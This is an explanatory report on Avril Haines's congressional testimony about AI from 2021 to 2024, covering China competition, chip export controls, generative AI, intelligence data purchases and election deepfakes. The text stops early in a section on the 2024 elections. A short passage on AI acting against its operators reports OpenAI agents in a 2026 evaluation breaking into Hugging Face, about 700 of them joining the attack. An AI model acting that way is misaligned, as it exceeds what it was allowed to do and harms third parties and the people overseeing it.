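# Avril Haines's Testimony to Congress on Artificial Intelligence, 2021–2024

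## What were these hearings, and how much did they say about AI?

Avril Haines was the United States' Director of National Intelligence (DNI) throughout Joe Biden's presidency, from January 2021 to January 2025. The DNI heads the intelligence community, the group of government intelligence agencies that includes the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and parts of the FBI. Congress created the post in 2004, after investigators of the September 2001 attacks found that the agencies had failed to share what they knew. Haines, a lawyer and former deputy director of the CIA, was the first woman in the post.

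Part of the director of national intelligence's job is to tell Congress, publicly and once a year, what the intelligence agencies think the country should worry about. The agencies put their view in writing in the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report that looks mainly at the year ahead. Senator Tim Kaine put the 2023 edition at 40 pages. As Haines described it to senators, the 2022 edition began with rival states (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), then covered dangers that cross borders, such as pandemics, organized crime and climate change, and ended with regional conflicts. She presented the report and took questions on it, usually alongside other agency heads, at what Congress calls a worldwide threats hearing.

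Congress had held these hearings by custom for well over a decade before they lapsed in 2020. According to CBS News's *China is "unparalleled priority" among world threats, top U.S. intelligence officials say*, intelligence leaders balked at testifying in public that year because President Trump had earlier rebuked his officials for assessments that seemed to conflict with his policies. Haines's first appearance, in April 2021, was the first such hearing since 2019. A year later, Senate Intelligence Committee chairman Mark Warner told the witnesses that Congress had since written the briefing into law, according to CQ Congressional Transcripts' *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Worldwide Threats* (2022).

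Haines went before three committees each year: Senate Intelligence, House Intelligence and Senate Armed Services. That makes twelve hearings. Six of them, in order:

- 14 April 2021, Senate Intelligence
- 15 April 2021, House Intelligence
- 10 March 2022, Senate Intelligence
- 8 March 2023, Senate Intelligence
- 4 May 2023, Senate Armed Services
- 11 March 2024, Senate Intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Congressional Testimonies 2024* (2024) also lists Haines's appearance on 15 May 2024 at a separate Senate Intelligence hearing on foreign threats to that year's elections.

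### How a hearing runs

The session of 8 March 2023 was fairly typical. It ran from 10:11 in the morning to 12:34, according to the official record, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024). In those two hours and 23 minutes, sixteen senators and five agency heads had to cover issues from around the world. Warner and the vice chairman, Marco Rubio, spoke first. Haines then read a single opening statement "for the group", and the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) only answered questions. Senators took turns by seniority, with a few minutes each. (Warner had asked them the year before to keep to five.) The witnesses then moved to a secure room for the classified session, which the committee does not publish.

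This format leaves little room for any one subject. The opening statement is short. After the one in 2021, Warner joked that he had heard "as many awful things in ten minutes" as he could lately remember. Any other topic reached the public record only if a senator used part of a five-minute turn to raise it, and in 2022 most of those turns went to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had begun two weeks earlier.

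The Senate Armed Services Committee used a slightly different format on 4 May 2023, when its two witnesses, Haines and the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, each read an opening statement. Only Berrier's mentioned AI, so a quotation from that day's "opening testimony" needs to identify the speaker. The omission from Haines's statement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the hearing came two months after the report and she told the senators that she would focus on updating the agencies' views rather than repeat what was already in it.

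Haines also left a good deal for the closed session. That same morning she asked to save her answers on Russia's growing aggressiveness and Iran's seizure of a tanker for it, and she offered to say more there about AI's effect on intelligence work. The public transcripts are best taken as a minimum, because they show only what she was willing to say in front of foreign governments.

### How to read what she said

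When Haines told a committee that "we assess" something, she was reporting the judgment of analysts across the agencies, not necessarily her own opinion. She could be exact about where the agencies disagreed, as she was in March 2023 when Senator Susan Collins pressed her on the origin of COVID-19. She said four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, leaned with low confidence towards natural exposure to an infected animal. The FBI leaned towards a laboratory leak with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy did so with low confidence. She gave no such breakdown for anything she said about AI in the 2022 and 2023 Senate transcripts, so a reader cannot tell from them how sure the agencies were or whether they all agreed.

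A threat described as "leading" or "greatest" in these documents may be ranked only against others of the same kind. Senator Tom Cotton read out a line from the 2023 report that called racially and ethnically motivated extremists the "most lethal threat" to Americans, and asked Haines whether she was serious, given the number of people fentanyl kills. She answered that the line came from the chapter on terrorism and compared terrorists only with one another. She readily agreed that fentanyl was more lethal, with more than 100,000 deaths a year by her figure.

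Haines also avoided discussing policy when she could. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats* (2023), Senator Dan Sullivan invited her to agree that the country should produce more oil and gas. She declined to address policy, saying "It is not my role", but confirmed, as a matter of intelligence, that Russia uses energy as a weapon. When Senator Deb Fischer asked whether the administration was planning new arms control talks with Moscow, Haines said this was a matter for "the policy community" and that she was not sure she would even know. In March, when Senator John Cornyn asked about screening American investment abroad, she had replied "without prejudice to the policy question".

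Haines's job was to describe what a technology might do and what foreign governments intended to do with it. It was up to others to decide whether to regulate it, restrict its export or fund it, so if she recommended no AI law, we can't infer from that whether she wanted one.

Haines closed both of her 2023 opening statements by urging Congress to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad who use American communications services. The law was due to expire at the end of that year. She devoted far more of each statement to Section 702 than to AI.

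Some senators doubted that intelligence and policy were as separate as Haines suggested. In March 2022 the administration had declined to help Poland transfer MiG-29 fighter jets to Ukraine, and its spokesmen cited an intelligence assessment that Moscow might see the transfer as an escalation. Cotton asked what new intelligence supported the assessment. When Haines offered him a written product instead, he said that policymakers were using the agencies as "cover for their hesitancy". Senator Richard Burr, a former chairman of the committee, was gentler. He did not question the analysts' conclusion, but he pointed out that the United States had publicly approved of Poland sending the jets and had identified the danger only when they were to pass through American hands. To him that looked like a policy decision. Haines answered that objectivity was a core ethic of the profession and that she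 did not believe anyone had pressured the analysts.

Nothing said in public that day proves either side right, but Burr's point also applies to other subjects. An official can stay strictly neutral and still give one side of an argument its best quotation, and a warning about a fast-moving technology is easily used that way.

### How often AI came up

The early record contains little from Haines about AI. CBS News reported that at the 2021 Senate hearing, Warner named artificial intelligence as one of several technologies he feared the Chinese Communist Party would seek to dominate. The remarks it quoted from Haines's own statement were broader: China was challenging the United States "in multiple arenas" and trying to rewrite global norms in its favor. The story is not a transcript, so she may have mentioned AI elsewhere in her ten minutes. The 2022 record is firmer. In her opening statement,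 she said that China was challenging the United States technologically, economically and militarily. She also listed "the rapid development of destabilizing technologies" among the threats that cross borders, alongside organized crime and climate change. She said these threats would require sustained work by many countries, and perhaps more sacrifice than rivalry between states does. She then discussed the pandemic, climate change, migration, terrorism and organized crime individually, but did not return to technology. She gave the statement in March, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) familiar to the public.

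A search of three Senate transcripts for four terms gives these totals, with all speakers included:

| Hearing | "AI" | "artificial intelligence" | "generative" | "deepfake" | Haines's own uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2022, Intelligence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 8 March 2023, Intelligence | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | "AI" once, "artificial intelligence" twice |
| 4 May 2023, Armed Services | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | "generative AI" once |

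The only mention of AI in 2022 was a joke by Senator Angus King, who arrived late and remarked that if the Senate could apply AI to its schedule, it might not hold three hearings at the same time. A year later, Haines's prepared remarks included two sentences that paired AI with biotechnology. By May, senators were asking her about AI directly. Discussion of AI thus increased after ChatGPT, but remained limited.

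AI received little attention in the May hearing. The transcript uses "AI" 8 times, compared with 91 for "China" and 28 for "702", the surveillance law. Seven of the 8 uses come in the last few pages, in exchanges that Sullivan and the committee's chairman, Jack Reed, started. Senator Kaine made a similar count that morning. He complained that only two of the report's 40 pages dealt with the Western Hemisphere, and took it as a sign that the region deserved more attention.

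A word count can mislead in several ways, some of them mechanical. The search has to match whole words, since the letters "ai" also occur in "said" and "Ukraine". The figure of 91 leaves out some twenty uses of "China's", along with every "Beijing" and "PRC", so it understates China's lead in the count. The transcripts also contain errors. The Armed Services transcript has Haines agreeing that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, was "driving tourism" in Africa, where she must have said "terrorism", and it attributes to Senator Budd a line that is plainly one of her answers. With counts this small, one such error would change the result.

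A more serious problem is that counting terms can misrepresent how much was said about a subject, because speakers repeat some terms more than others. Eleven of the 28 uses of "702" come from Haines's opening statement, where she was making a request about it and named it repeatedly. Her answer to Reed on AI was about 190 words long and used the term once. The count also misses her March 2023 warning that foreign states' abuse of digital technology would become more "automated", which bears on AI but contains none of the four search terms.

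The totals also cover only spoken words from two of the four years and leave out the written assessments. They are enough to show that AI was a minor topic in these three hearings, but they don't measure how much work the agencies were doing on it.

They also don't show what she was talking about when she used the words. Haines named AI four times across the three hearings, two of them in a single exchange with Senator Bob Casey about American firms that invest in China.

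## What did she say about competition with China over AI?

Haines spoke about China in every opening statement, but she did not mention AI in that part of her remarks until later. In 2021 and 2022, she did little more than list the areas in which China was challenging the United States, including technology.

In March 2023, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's record, Haines told senators that the Chinese Communist Party was forcing foreign companies to hand over technology and intellectual property, and making other countries depend on Chinese supplies that it could cut off in a crisis. Two days earlier, President Xi Jinping had publicly accused the United States of suppressing China. Haines took the speech as a sign that Xi was worried about the economy and about China's ability to innovate on its own, "challenges that he now blames on the United States". She mentioned AI only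 near the end of her statement, in a warning about technologies that were spreading faster than anyone could set rules for them, and she did not connect the warning with China.

Two months later, before the Senate Armed Services Committee, she described a more confident Xi. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department had restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Haines said Beijing wanted to avoid provoking more such measures while it tried to narrow the technological gap. But Xi, she said, "remains confident that Beijing can innovate its way to the technological frontier", whatever restrictions the United States and its allies imposed.

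Haines first listed AI among China's plans in March 2024, when she told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Xi was counting on investments in AI, robotics, advanced manufacturing and high-performance computing to raise productivity and growth. She said he was "increasingly concerned" about America's ability to interfere. She also said that Chinese leaders had begun to retaliate over the past year in ways that imposed some real costs on American firms, but had held back enough to avoid hurting China's own economy.

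Within ten months, Haines had gone from describing Xi's confidence that China would reach the frontier of AI to describing his concern about delays. A leader can hold both views at once. Both statements were about what Xi believed, and she did not say publicly how the agencies knew. She also did not say that the agencies shared his confidence.

In her 2024 statement, Haines also explained that Xi needed AI mainly to remedy slow growth. She described youth unemployment of around 14.9 percent, a contracting property market, heavy local debts and an aging, shrinking population. She doubted that Xi's insistence on central control would solve these problems.

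The best-known military claim from these hearings came from General Berrier, who said in May 2023 that China's armed forces expected AI and quantum technology to bring "a major revolution in military affairs". Haines came closest to the subject that day when Senator Roger Wicker asked whether China spends more on its military than it admits. She pointed to "civil military fusion", under which the Chinese military adapts and uses much of what civilian industry produces. If that holds for AI, a commercial Chinese model could also be a military asset, but she did not draw that conclusion.

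### How China gets the technology

At the March 2023 hearing, Warner said it had taken years to persuade people that the Chinese telecom company Huawei was a security threat, and he did not want to repeat the experience. He asked all five agency heads whether national security now had to include who leads in fields that do not look like security matters, such as AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and advanced energy.

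All five agreed. Haines said she "absolutely" did, and added that over her lifetime private companies had produced more and more of the critical innovations. The agencies therefore had to work with companies to understand what they were inventing and help them protect it. CIA director William Burns went further, calling technology the main arena of competition with China and the main factor in the CIA's own future.

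Haines's agreement with the chairman's leading question is weak evidence of what the agencies had found. Her remark about companies is more useful, because it explains why so much of the morning's discussion of China was about business. If private firms hold the technology, China can get it by dealing with them.

Senator Cornyn was worried about American investments in China, which an earlier witness had valued at $2.3 trillion. He said this money was financing China's economic and military rise. The government already reviews foreign investment in the United States, and Cornyn asked whether Haines would support a system that made American investment abroad more visible. She set the policy question aside, but said greater transparency would give the agencies more information, which would be valuable.

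Senator Casey, who was working with Cornyn on a bill to review such investment, asked about venture capital and private equity firms in particular. Haines began with the fields in which China hopes to gain a disproportionate advantage, among them AI, quantum computing, high-performance computing and semiconductors. She then described three ways in which it pursues that advantage:

- **Legal compulsion.** A Western company that opens an office or a plant in China comes under laws that let the state demand information it holds there.
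- **Espionage.** China also takes information from Western companies outside its borders, by spying and other means.
- **Control of supply chains.** If China controls a critical link, it can withhold goods that the United States needs for its defense.

Haines had already discussed supply chains that morning with Senator King. He read out figures from the written assessment showing that China was on track to control 65 percent of the lithium-ion battery market and made 80 percent of the world's solar panels. Haines told him that Beijing wanted to control global supply chains as well as build its own. For example, it had passed laws on rare earth elements that let it "turn the dial" on exports and imports.

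As an example of what such control could do, she told Casey that American export controls on semiconductors were hurting Russia's ability to fight in Ukraine. She did not want China to be able to do the same to the United States.

Haines's answer explained the risks for a company that operates in China well, but Casey had asked about investors. A venture fund that buys a stake in a Beijing AI start-up may have no factory there and no trade secrets to lose. The worry in that case is that the fund gives the start-up money, contacts and advice. Haines said almost nothing about that, so her answer supports the case for reviewing investment less directly than it seems to.

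Casey then asked Haines which sectors concerned her most from a purely national security point of view. She named semiconductors, AI, advanced computing, quantum computing, biotechnology and bio-manufacturing, without ranking them. She had already said that the concern did not cover everything and that she was not ruling out an economic relationship with China. Five months later President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, but not biotechnology.

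Haines and Casey discussed AI as something China wanted to acquire, but FBI director Christopher Wray said China was already using it. When Senator Michael Bennet asked him what danger the Chinese-owned video app TikTok posed to ordinary Americans, Wray replied that the Chinese government gathers vast amounts of personal data and uses AI, among other tools, to choose targets for espionage and intellectual property theft. As an example of this data gathering, he said China stole the personal information of half the US population by hacking the credit bureau Equifax. On this view, better AI makes old thefts more damaging, because China can get more out of data it took years ago.

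### Taiwan's chips

Haines gave figures on chips in May 2023, when Senator Rick Scott asked what would happen to the American economy if China invaded Taiwan and the United States came to the island's aid. She said she could not be precise because the effect would depend so much on the scenario, and noted that think tanks and others had studied the question.

She then turned to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. If an invasion blocked its output, she told the Senate Armed Services Committee, the world economy would lose between $600 billion and over $1 trillion a year for the first several years. She said that over 90 percent of advanced chips come from Taiwan and that they go into almost every category of electronic device. The American economy would suffer, but she indicated that China's would suffer more if it could not get the chips. She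 called the range "the general estimate", so it is unclear whether the agencies had calculated it themselves.

AI depends on these chips more than most industries do. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of simple calculations across thousands of specialized chips at once, and the finished model needs chips every time someone uses it. The American company Nvidia designs most of the training chips but relies on TSMC to make them. A long interruption at TSMC would therefore hold back AI development in the United States and many other countries.

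Haines did not draw that link in her answer to Scott, which was about electronics in general. The dollar figures are for the whole world economy, so they can't be taken as her estimate of what a war over Taiwan would cost the AI industry.

Chips came up again in March 2024, when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked witnesses other than Haines how the NSA and the FBI were protecting chipmakers and research centers, such as the one in Albany, New York. She noted that, according to that year's written assessment, China lagged behind the United States in developing the most advanced chips, which gave it a reason to steal American technology. General Timothy Haugh, the NSA's director, said he expected China to be "relentless" and that his agency was publishing unclassified warnings with allies and companies. Wray added that the FBI had counterintelligence task forces in all 56 field offices.

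Rubio also asked Wray about TikTok that afternoon. He said ByteDance, the app's Chinese parent, owned one of the world's best AI algorithms, which learns from users' behavior what to show them next. Wray agreed that Chinese law would require the company to hand over its data if the Communist Party asked for it.

### How her account has held up

Haines said Xi believed that China would reach the AI frontier despite the restrictions, and later evidence can test that belief. She did not estimate in these statements and answers how far behind China was, so she made no forecast of her own that events could prove right or wrong.

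The intelligence agencies described China's ambitions more bluntly in the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, published under Haines's successor, Tulsi Gabbard. They judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The assessment treats leadership in AI as a goal in its own right, whereas Haines had presented AI as one of several technologies that Xi was counting on for growth.

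In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, so China was close behind the leaders. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power could run and modify it.

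In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. Some American legislators see Chinese AI as a security risk, and in June 2025 members of both parties introduced a bill to keep it out of federal agencies.

Reliance on Chinese AI models resembles the dependence on Chinese supplies that Haines described to King and Casey, though in these exchanges she spoke only of minerals and chips. One difference is that China can't take back a model that a company has already downloaded, whereas it can stop a shipment of rare earths. It could still stop releasing new models, and existing ones might contain hidden flaws. The technology is also moving in the opposite direction, since Haines's concern in her exchange with Casey was American knowledge going to China, and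 here American firms are choosing to adopt Chinese products.

### Have the restrictions slowed China?

Some of the evidence that the American controls have had an effect comes from Haines. By her account, Beijing was trying to avoid further restrictions in 2023, and by 2024 Xi was more worried about American interference and his government was retaliating against American firms. Governments don't usually react this way to measures that have no effect, although Xi may have been more worried about future restrictions than existing ones. China's lag in advanced chips, which Gillibrand cited, also suggests that the controls had an effect, but China was behind before they began.

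Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, gave a more direct account in 2024, when he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

However, DeepSeek released R1 little more than two years after the export controls of October 2022. If the controls were meant to keep Chinese models far behind American ones, they have failed. They may even have helped Chinese industry in the long run by giving it a reason to develop its own chips. Haines said in 2024 that Beijing was pursuing technological self-reliance and expanding its efforts to buy, steal or compel what it could not yet make. But China had been seeking self-reliance for years before the controls, so they don't fully explain its efforts.

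R1 alone can't settle the question, because nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got without the controls. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, they might have caught up or taken the lead. Benchmark scores also measure how good a country's best model is, not how many copies of it the country can run. A shortage of chips could limit how many users and AI agents China can support even if its best model is nearly as good as America's. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers and raised their costs without keeping them far from the frontier, which is close to what Haines said Xi expected.

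## What did she tell legislators generative AI would change?

Haines told legislators that AI would be disruptive and that the intelligence agencies did not yet know how. She described only one specific effect of generative AI, which was that people running foreign influence operations no longer needed to know a country's language to write believable falsehoods in it. Other people did most of the talking about cyber attacks and weapons.

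### Technology moving faster than the rules

Her argument started with technology in general. Near the end of her statement on 8 March 2023, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The 2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024), she named "two indirect threats" from that year's report, which were foreign governments' abuse of digital technology to distort information and the pace of new technology, particularly AI and biotechnology. She didn't explain what made them indirect, but she had said earlier that emerging technologies were compounding the country's other problems through their effects on governance, business, society and intelligence, which suggests that she saw AI mostly as making existing dangers worse.

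Haines began by saying that AI and biotechnology were developing and spreading faster than companies and governments could agree on norms for their use, protect people's privacy and prevent dangerous outcomes. Norms are shared expectations about acceptable conduct, which may or may not become law. In early 2023, for example, AI developers disagreed about whether it was responsible to publish a powerful model's weights for anyone to download. By including companies, Haines was saying that the firms making the technology couldn't keep up with it either.

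She also expected that, as technologies combined, they would bring breakthroughs that were "not as predictable", and with them a risk that "more interconnected, asymmetric threats" would develop quickly. Asymmetric threats let a weaker party use few resources to do serious harm to a stronger one.

Haines gave no example, but Fabio Urbina and colleagues had described a good one the year before in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company's software designed molecules for possible use as medicines and penalized those likely to be toxic. As an experiment, the researchers set it to favor toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, which was not in its training data. The researchers made none of these substances, and manufacturing one would be difficult, but a small change had been enough to make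 software built for medicine design potential weapons.

Haines worried that governments could neither see a breakthrough coming nor legislate quickly. Her argument depends on both points, because governments that saw a breakthrough coming could prepare for it even if they legislated slowly, and a surprise would matter less if they could legislate quickly.

The European Union's AI Act fits her account well. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The law came into force in August 2024, with many of its obligations due only later. Rules can also be missing because governments disagree about whether they want them. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

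### "Our hands around what the potential is"

Two months after that statement, on 4 May 2023, Senator Reed asked Haines about AI directly, partly to fill time. He was chairing the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing and keeping the public session open for Senator Sullivan, who was on his way. AI was in the news that day, with Vice President Kamala Harris meeting the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House.

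Reed called AI "the next great step" after the spread of virtual media. He asked Haines whether she was concerned that it would disrupt life dramatically, whether there were steps to start considering now, and what the intelligence agencies were doing.

Haines told him he was wise to focus on the subject and agreed that AI would have a disruptive impact. She said analysts were writing about how it might affect different parts of society and could already see some effects on intelligence activities, which she offered to discuss in closed session. She then acknowledged that "we do not yet have our hands around what the potential is".

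She then described how the agencies were trying to find out what generative AI would change. Many had set up task forces of experts that paid particular attention to generative AI. Her office was also connecting groups of government experts with people in the private sector working on the newest systems, so that the agencies could learn what those people expected the technology to do.

This part of the answer helps explain the admission. Intelligence agencies normally have an advantage over the public because they can collect secrets abroad. In 2023, however, the most advanced generative models came from American companies, and the people who knew the most about them worked there. An agency that wanted to know what the next model could do had to ask the companies, much like anyone else, although it could probably get better access.

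Haines gave Chairman Reed a warning but did not answer his question about what steps to take. This was consistent with her usual refusal to discuss policy. Reed thanked her and moved on to the military equipment left behind in Afghanistan.

Sullivan arrived soon afterwards and returned to AI, asking whether Haines had read a "very long and insightful piece" by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and a senior professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). This was almost certainly "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution", published in the *Wall Street Journal* that February. The third author was Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's college of computing. Schmidt, whom Sullivan called the founder of Google, was its former chief executive. The essay compares generative AI with the invention of printing. It mainly warns that people will come to rely on answers that nobody can fully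 explain, because a model does not show how it reached them or which sources it used.

Haines knew which essay he meant and apologized for not having read it yet, saying it was "on my pile". Sullivan told her that it was "pretty scary" and contained chilling insights into what AI could mean for national security. He complained that some technology companies were calling AI the best thing since sliced bread while other people said it would "doom the world". He did not want to leave the companies fully in charge, so he asked the agencies to study the subject in depth and report back to the committee, in public or in secret.

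Haines replied, "I will do that." Sullivan had just urged her again to read the essay, so she may have been promising only to read it. Because he was willing to accept a classified answer, the agencies could also have delivered a full study without the public hearing of it. Sullivan then turned to energy, which he called his favorite topic, and spoke about it for much longer.

### The position in 2024

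Haines gave a more definite example the following spring. *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (Haines, 2024) mentions AI twice, once as an investment that Xi was counting on for growth and once as a tool for influence operations. She read almost the same text to House members the next morning, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024).

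She now said that new technologies, environmental change and economic strain were affecting every kind of threat she covered, rather than presenting the pace of technology as a separate threat. These forces were increasing instability and making it "that much more challenging for us to forecast developments". In 2023 she had said that breakthroughs would be hard to predict. Now she made the broader claim that technology was making the rest of the world harder to predict too.

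The written assessment for 2024 discussed AI in more detail than Haines did aloud. It described the technology as entering its "industrial age" and warned of unintended consequences, including computer viruses and chemical weapons created with AI. Haines did not repeat this language in either opening statement.

A chemical weapon made with the help of generative AI is an "unintended" consequence from the developer's point of view, though whoever makes the weapon presumably means to. A company may release a model to help chemists, and one of its users may want a poison. Similarly, a criminal can ask a model that writes software to write a virus.

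The 2025 assessment had no separate section on emerging technology. It opened with drug cartels and terrorists, and discussed AI mainly as something that rival states were developing or using. Haines had taken a broader view in March 2023, when she treated the speed of the technology as a problem in itself, whoever was behind it. A new administration had chosen new priorities for the report, so the change of format doesn't prove that analysts had changed their minds. Gabbard's first Senate hearing did little to clarify this, because senators spent much of it on a group chat in which senior officials had discussed air strikes on Yemen. *The Atlantic*, whose editor had been included in the chat, had revealed it the day before.

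### Cyber attacks and weapons

In 2024, Haines told legislators that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, had risen by roughly 74 percent worldwide in 2023, and that American organizations were the most frequent targets. She did not connect the rise with AI, although she mentioned it immediately after her warning about generative AI, and 2023 was the first full year in which the public could use ChatGPT. She went on to describe LockBit, a group based in Russia that was in the older business of supplying ransomware to other criminals as a service. LockBit was responsible for nearly a quarter of the attacks that anyone claimed.

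It was Warner who said, in his opening remarks, that AI could speed up cyberattacks just as it sped up the writing of software, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025). He also warned that advances in biotechnology might create new pathogens.

Senator Mike Rounds returned to the point about biology later that afternoon. He believed the United States led the world in AI, but he feared that China and Russia would use the technology to develop biological weapons quickly. He thought this was probably as great a threat as any the country faced, and he cited several pages of the written assessment in support. He wasn't sure whom to ask, so he started with Wray, the FBI director.

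Wray instead said that the FBI's priorities included protecting American AI from theft, especially by China, and that "one of the best weapons against AI is better AI". He had suggested that others might want to add a military perspective, but Rounds used his remaining time to read another line from the assessment, which said that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea probably still had the ability to produce and use pathogens and toxins. Neither Haines nor the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency spoke.

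So the public record contains a senator's worry about AI and biological weapons, but no assessment of it from Haines. The line Rounds read out also complicates his argument, because if those four governments can already make such weapons, AI might help them make better ones but wouldn't give them a new capability. Nobody at the hearing discussed small groups with no laboratory experience, for whom AI could make more difference because a model might give them expert advice they can't get from people.

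### AI inside the agencies

Haines said very little in public about how the intelligence agencies used AI themselves. The most revealing discussion came in March 2024, when Warner asked her about the agencies' bulk purchases of personal data from commercial brokers, a topic not obviously related to AI.

She defended the purchases as increasingly critical to the agencies' work, citing commercial satellite images of the invasion of Ukraine. But she also said AI had made the practice more sensitive. People now leave traces of their daily lives in many databases. A single record often reveals little, but she said analytic tools that rely on AI can combine the records in ways that raise serious problems for privacy and civil liberties. A year of a phone's locations, for instance, shows where its owner sleeps, works, worships and sees a doctor.

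A year earlier, Haines had said that governments were struggling to protect privacy against new technology. Here she described how her own agencies faced that problem, though she did not say whether they were using such tools on the data they bought.

She told the Senate Intelligence Committee that an outside panel had studied the question and that all the agency heads had accepted its recommendations. Agencies were now instructed to catalogue the commercial data they acquired. A new framework set stricter guidance for the most sensitive kinds and required agencies to reconsider their purchases periodically.

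Senator Ron Wyden did not think internal guidance was enough. He quoted Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who had said that the amount of information for sale would "knock your socks off" and that the government would treat it as top secret if spies had collected it. Wyden asked whether the Constitution or any statute limited purchases of Americans' location data. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, replied that there were very clear guidelines and that his agency began by excluding data on US citizens and territory, but Wyden pointed out that this did not answer his question.

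Haines had already objected to proposals that would require agencies to show probable cause, the standard police must meet for a search warrant, before obtaining commercial data. She said agencies buy information about cyber threats to find weaknesses in computer systems, and at that stage they have no suspect. This is a good reason not to apply one rule to every kind of data, but it does not address Wyden's concern about the movements of individual Americans. Congress could write a rule for data on those movements without affecting cybersecurity reports.

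The other witnesses said a little more about AI as a tool. General Haugh said the NSA had set up an AI Security Center, which warned American developers about threats to their models and advised them on how to prevent misuse. It was also working out how to apply ethical and safety standards to the military's use of AI. At the House hearing the next day, the committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, said that getting American innovation into the work of the intelligence agencies and the military would define their success over the coming decades. Haines spoke next, but her prepared statement did not address the subject.

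The government set out a fuller public policy that October, when President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. In it, he directed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing human control over a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons.

### AI that acts against its operators

The dangers Haines described all came from people or governments: a foreign state might spread lies with AI, or a spy might steal a company's secrets. At the Senate hearings of March 2023, May 2023 and March 2024, nobody asked her about AI systems acting against the intentions of the people running them, and she did not raise the subject.

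The idea was already familiar by then. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, had asked in an open letter whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization to AI. In the week of the May hearing, Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, announced that he had left Google and warned of similar dangers. The closest any senator came to raising the idea was Sullivan's remark about people who thought AI would doom the world.

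One likely reason is that Haines was at the hearings to present foreign and transnational threats, and her agencies are organized to find out what other governments and groups intend to do. An American company's software acting against its makers' wishes does not fit easily into that work, even when the consequences are serious. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

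## What did she say about deepfakes and elections?

Haines first warned about propaganda in general. She told senators in her opening statement of 8 March 2023 that foreign states' misuse of digital technology would become more "pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex", and would probably outpace efforts to teach people to tell fact from propaganda. She may not have had generative AI in mind, since governments had been running automated social media accounts for years before ChatGPT.

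At the Armed Services hearing that May, she told Senator Jeanne Shaheen about the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which her office had opened in 2022 to coordinate intelligence on election interference and disinformation from abroad. Foreign malign influence means covert or deceptive efforts by a foreign government to sway another country's politics or public opinion. She also told Senator Mazie Hirono how the agencies warned election officials about threats. She did not mention AI in either answer.

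In March 2024, Haines said that generative AI had removed the language barrier for foreign propagandists, and that the threat was "particularly potent" because more than 60 elections would take place around the world that year. The next morning, Jim Himes told the House Intelligence Committee that the United States was approaching its first general election in the era of generative AI. He said nobody could have imagined fakes of such scale and sophistication a year earlier.

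Only Senator Gillibrand asked about the use of AI to deceive voters at the Senate Intelligence Committee's worldwide threats hearing that month. She cited research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which had found that leading image generators produced election disinformation 41 percent of the time when researchers prompted them for it. She asked every witness whether foreign adversaries intended to deceive American voters this way, and how the public would find out.

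Wray was not sure he could say that anyone had used AI specifically to target voters. Haines answered with an example from the war in Ukraine, a March 2022 deepfake (a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen) that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky asking Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Zelensky had to rebut it himself, and Haines said the United States had worked with the Ukrainians on that. The fake was crude and his rebuttal was quick, so the episode is stronger evidence that Russia was willing to try deepfakes than that they work. Gillibrand then said, for the record, that none of the witnesses had described a plan to tell the American people.

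### What AI adds to an influence operation

Haines gave her fullest account on 15 May 2024, at a separate Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on foreign threats to that year's elections. She appeared with Larissa Knapp of the FBI and Jen Easterly, head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their voting systems. An inside page of the official transcript, *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2024), misprints the date as 23 February.

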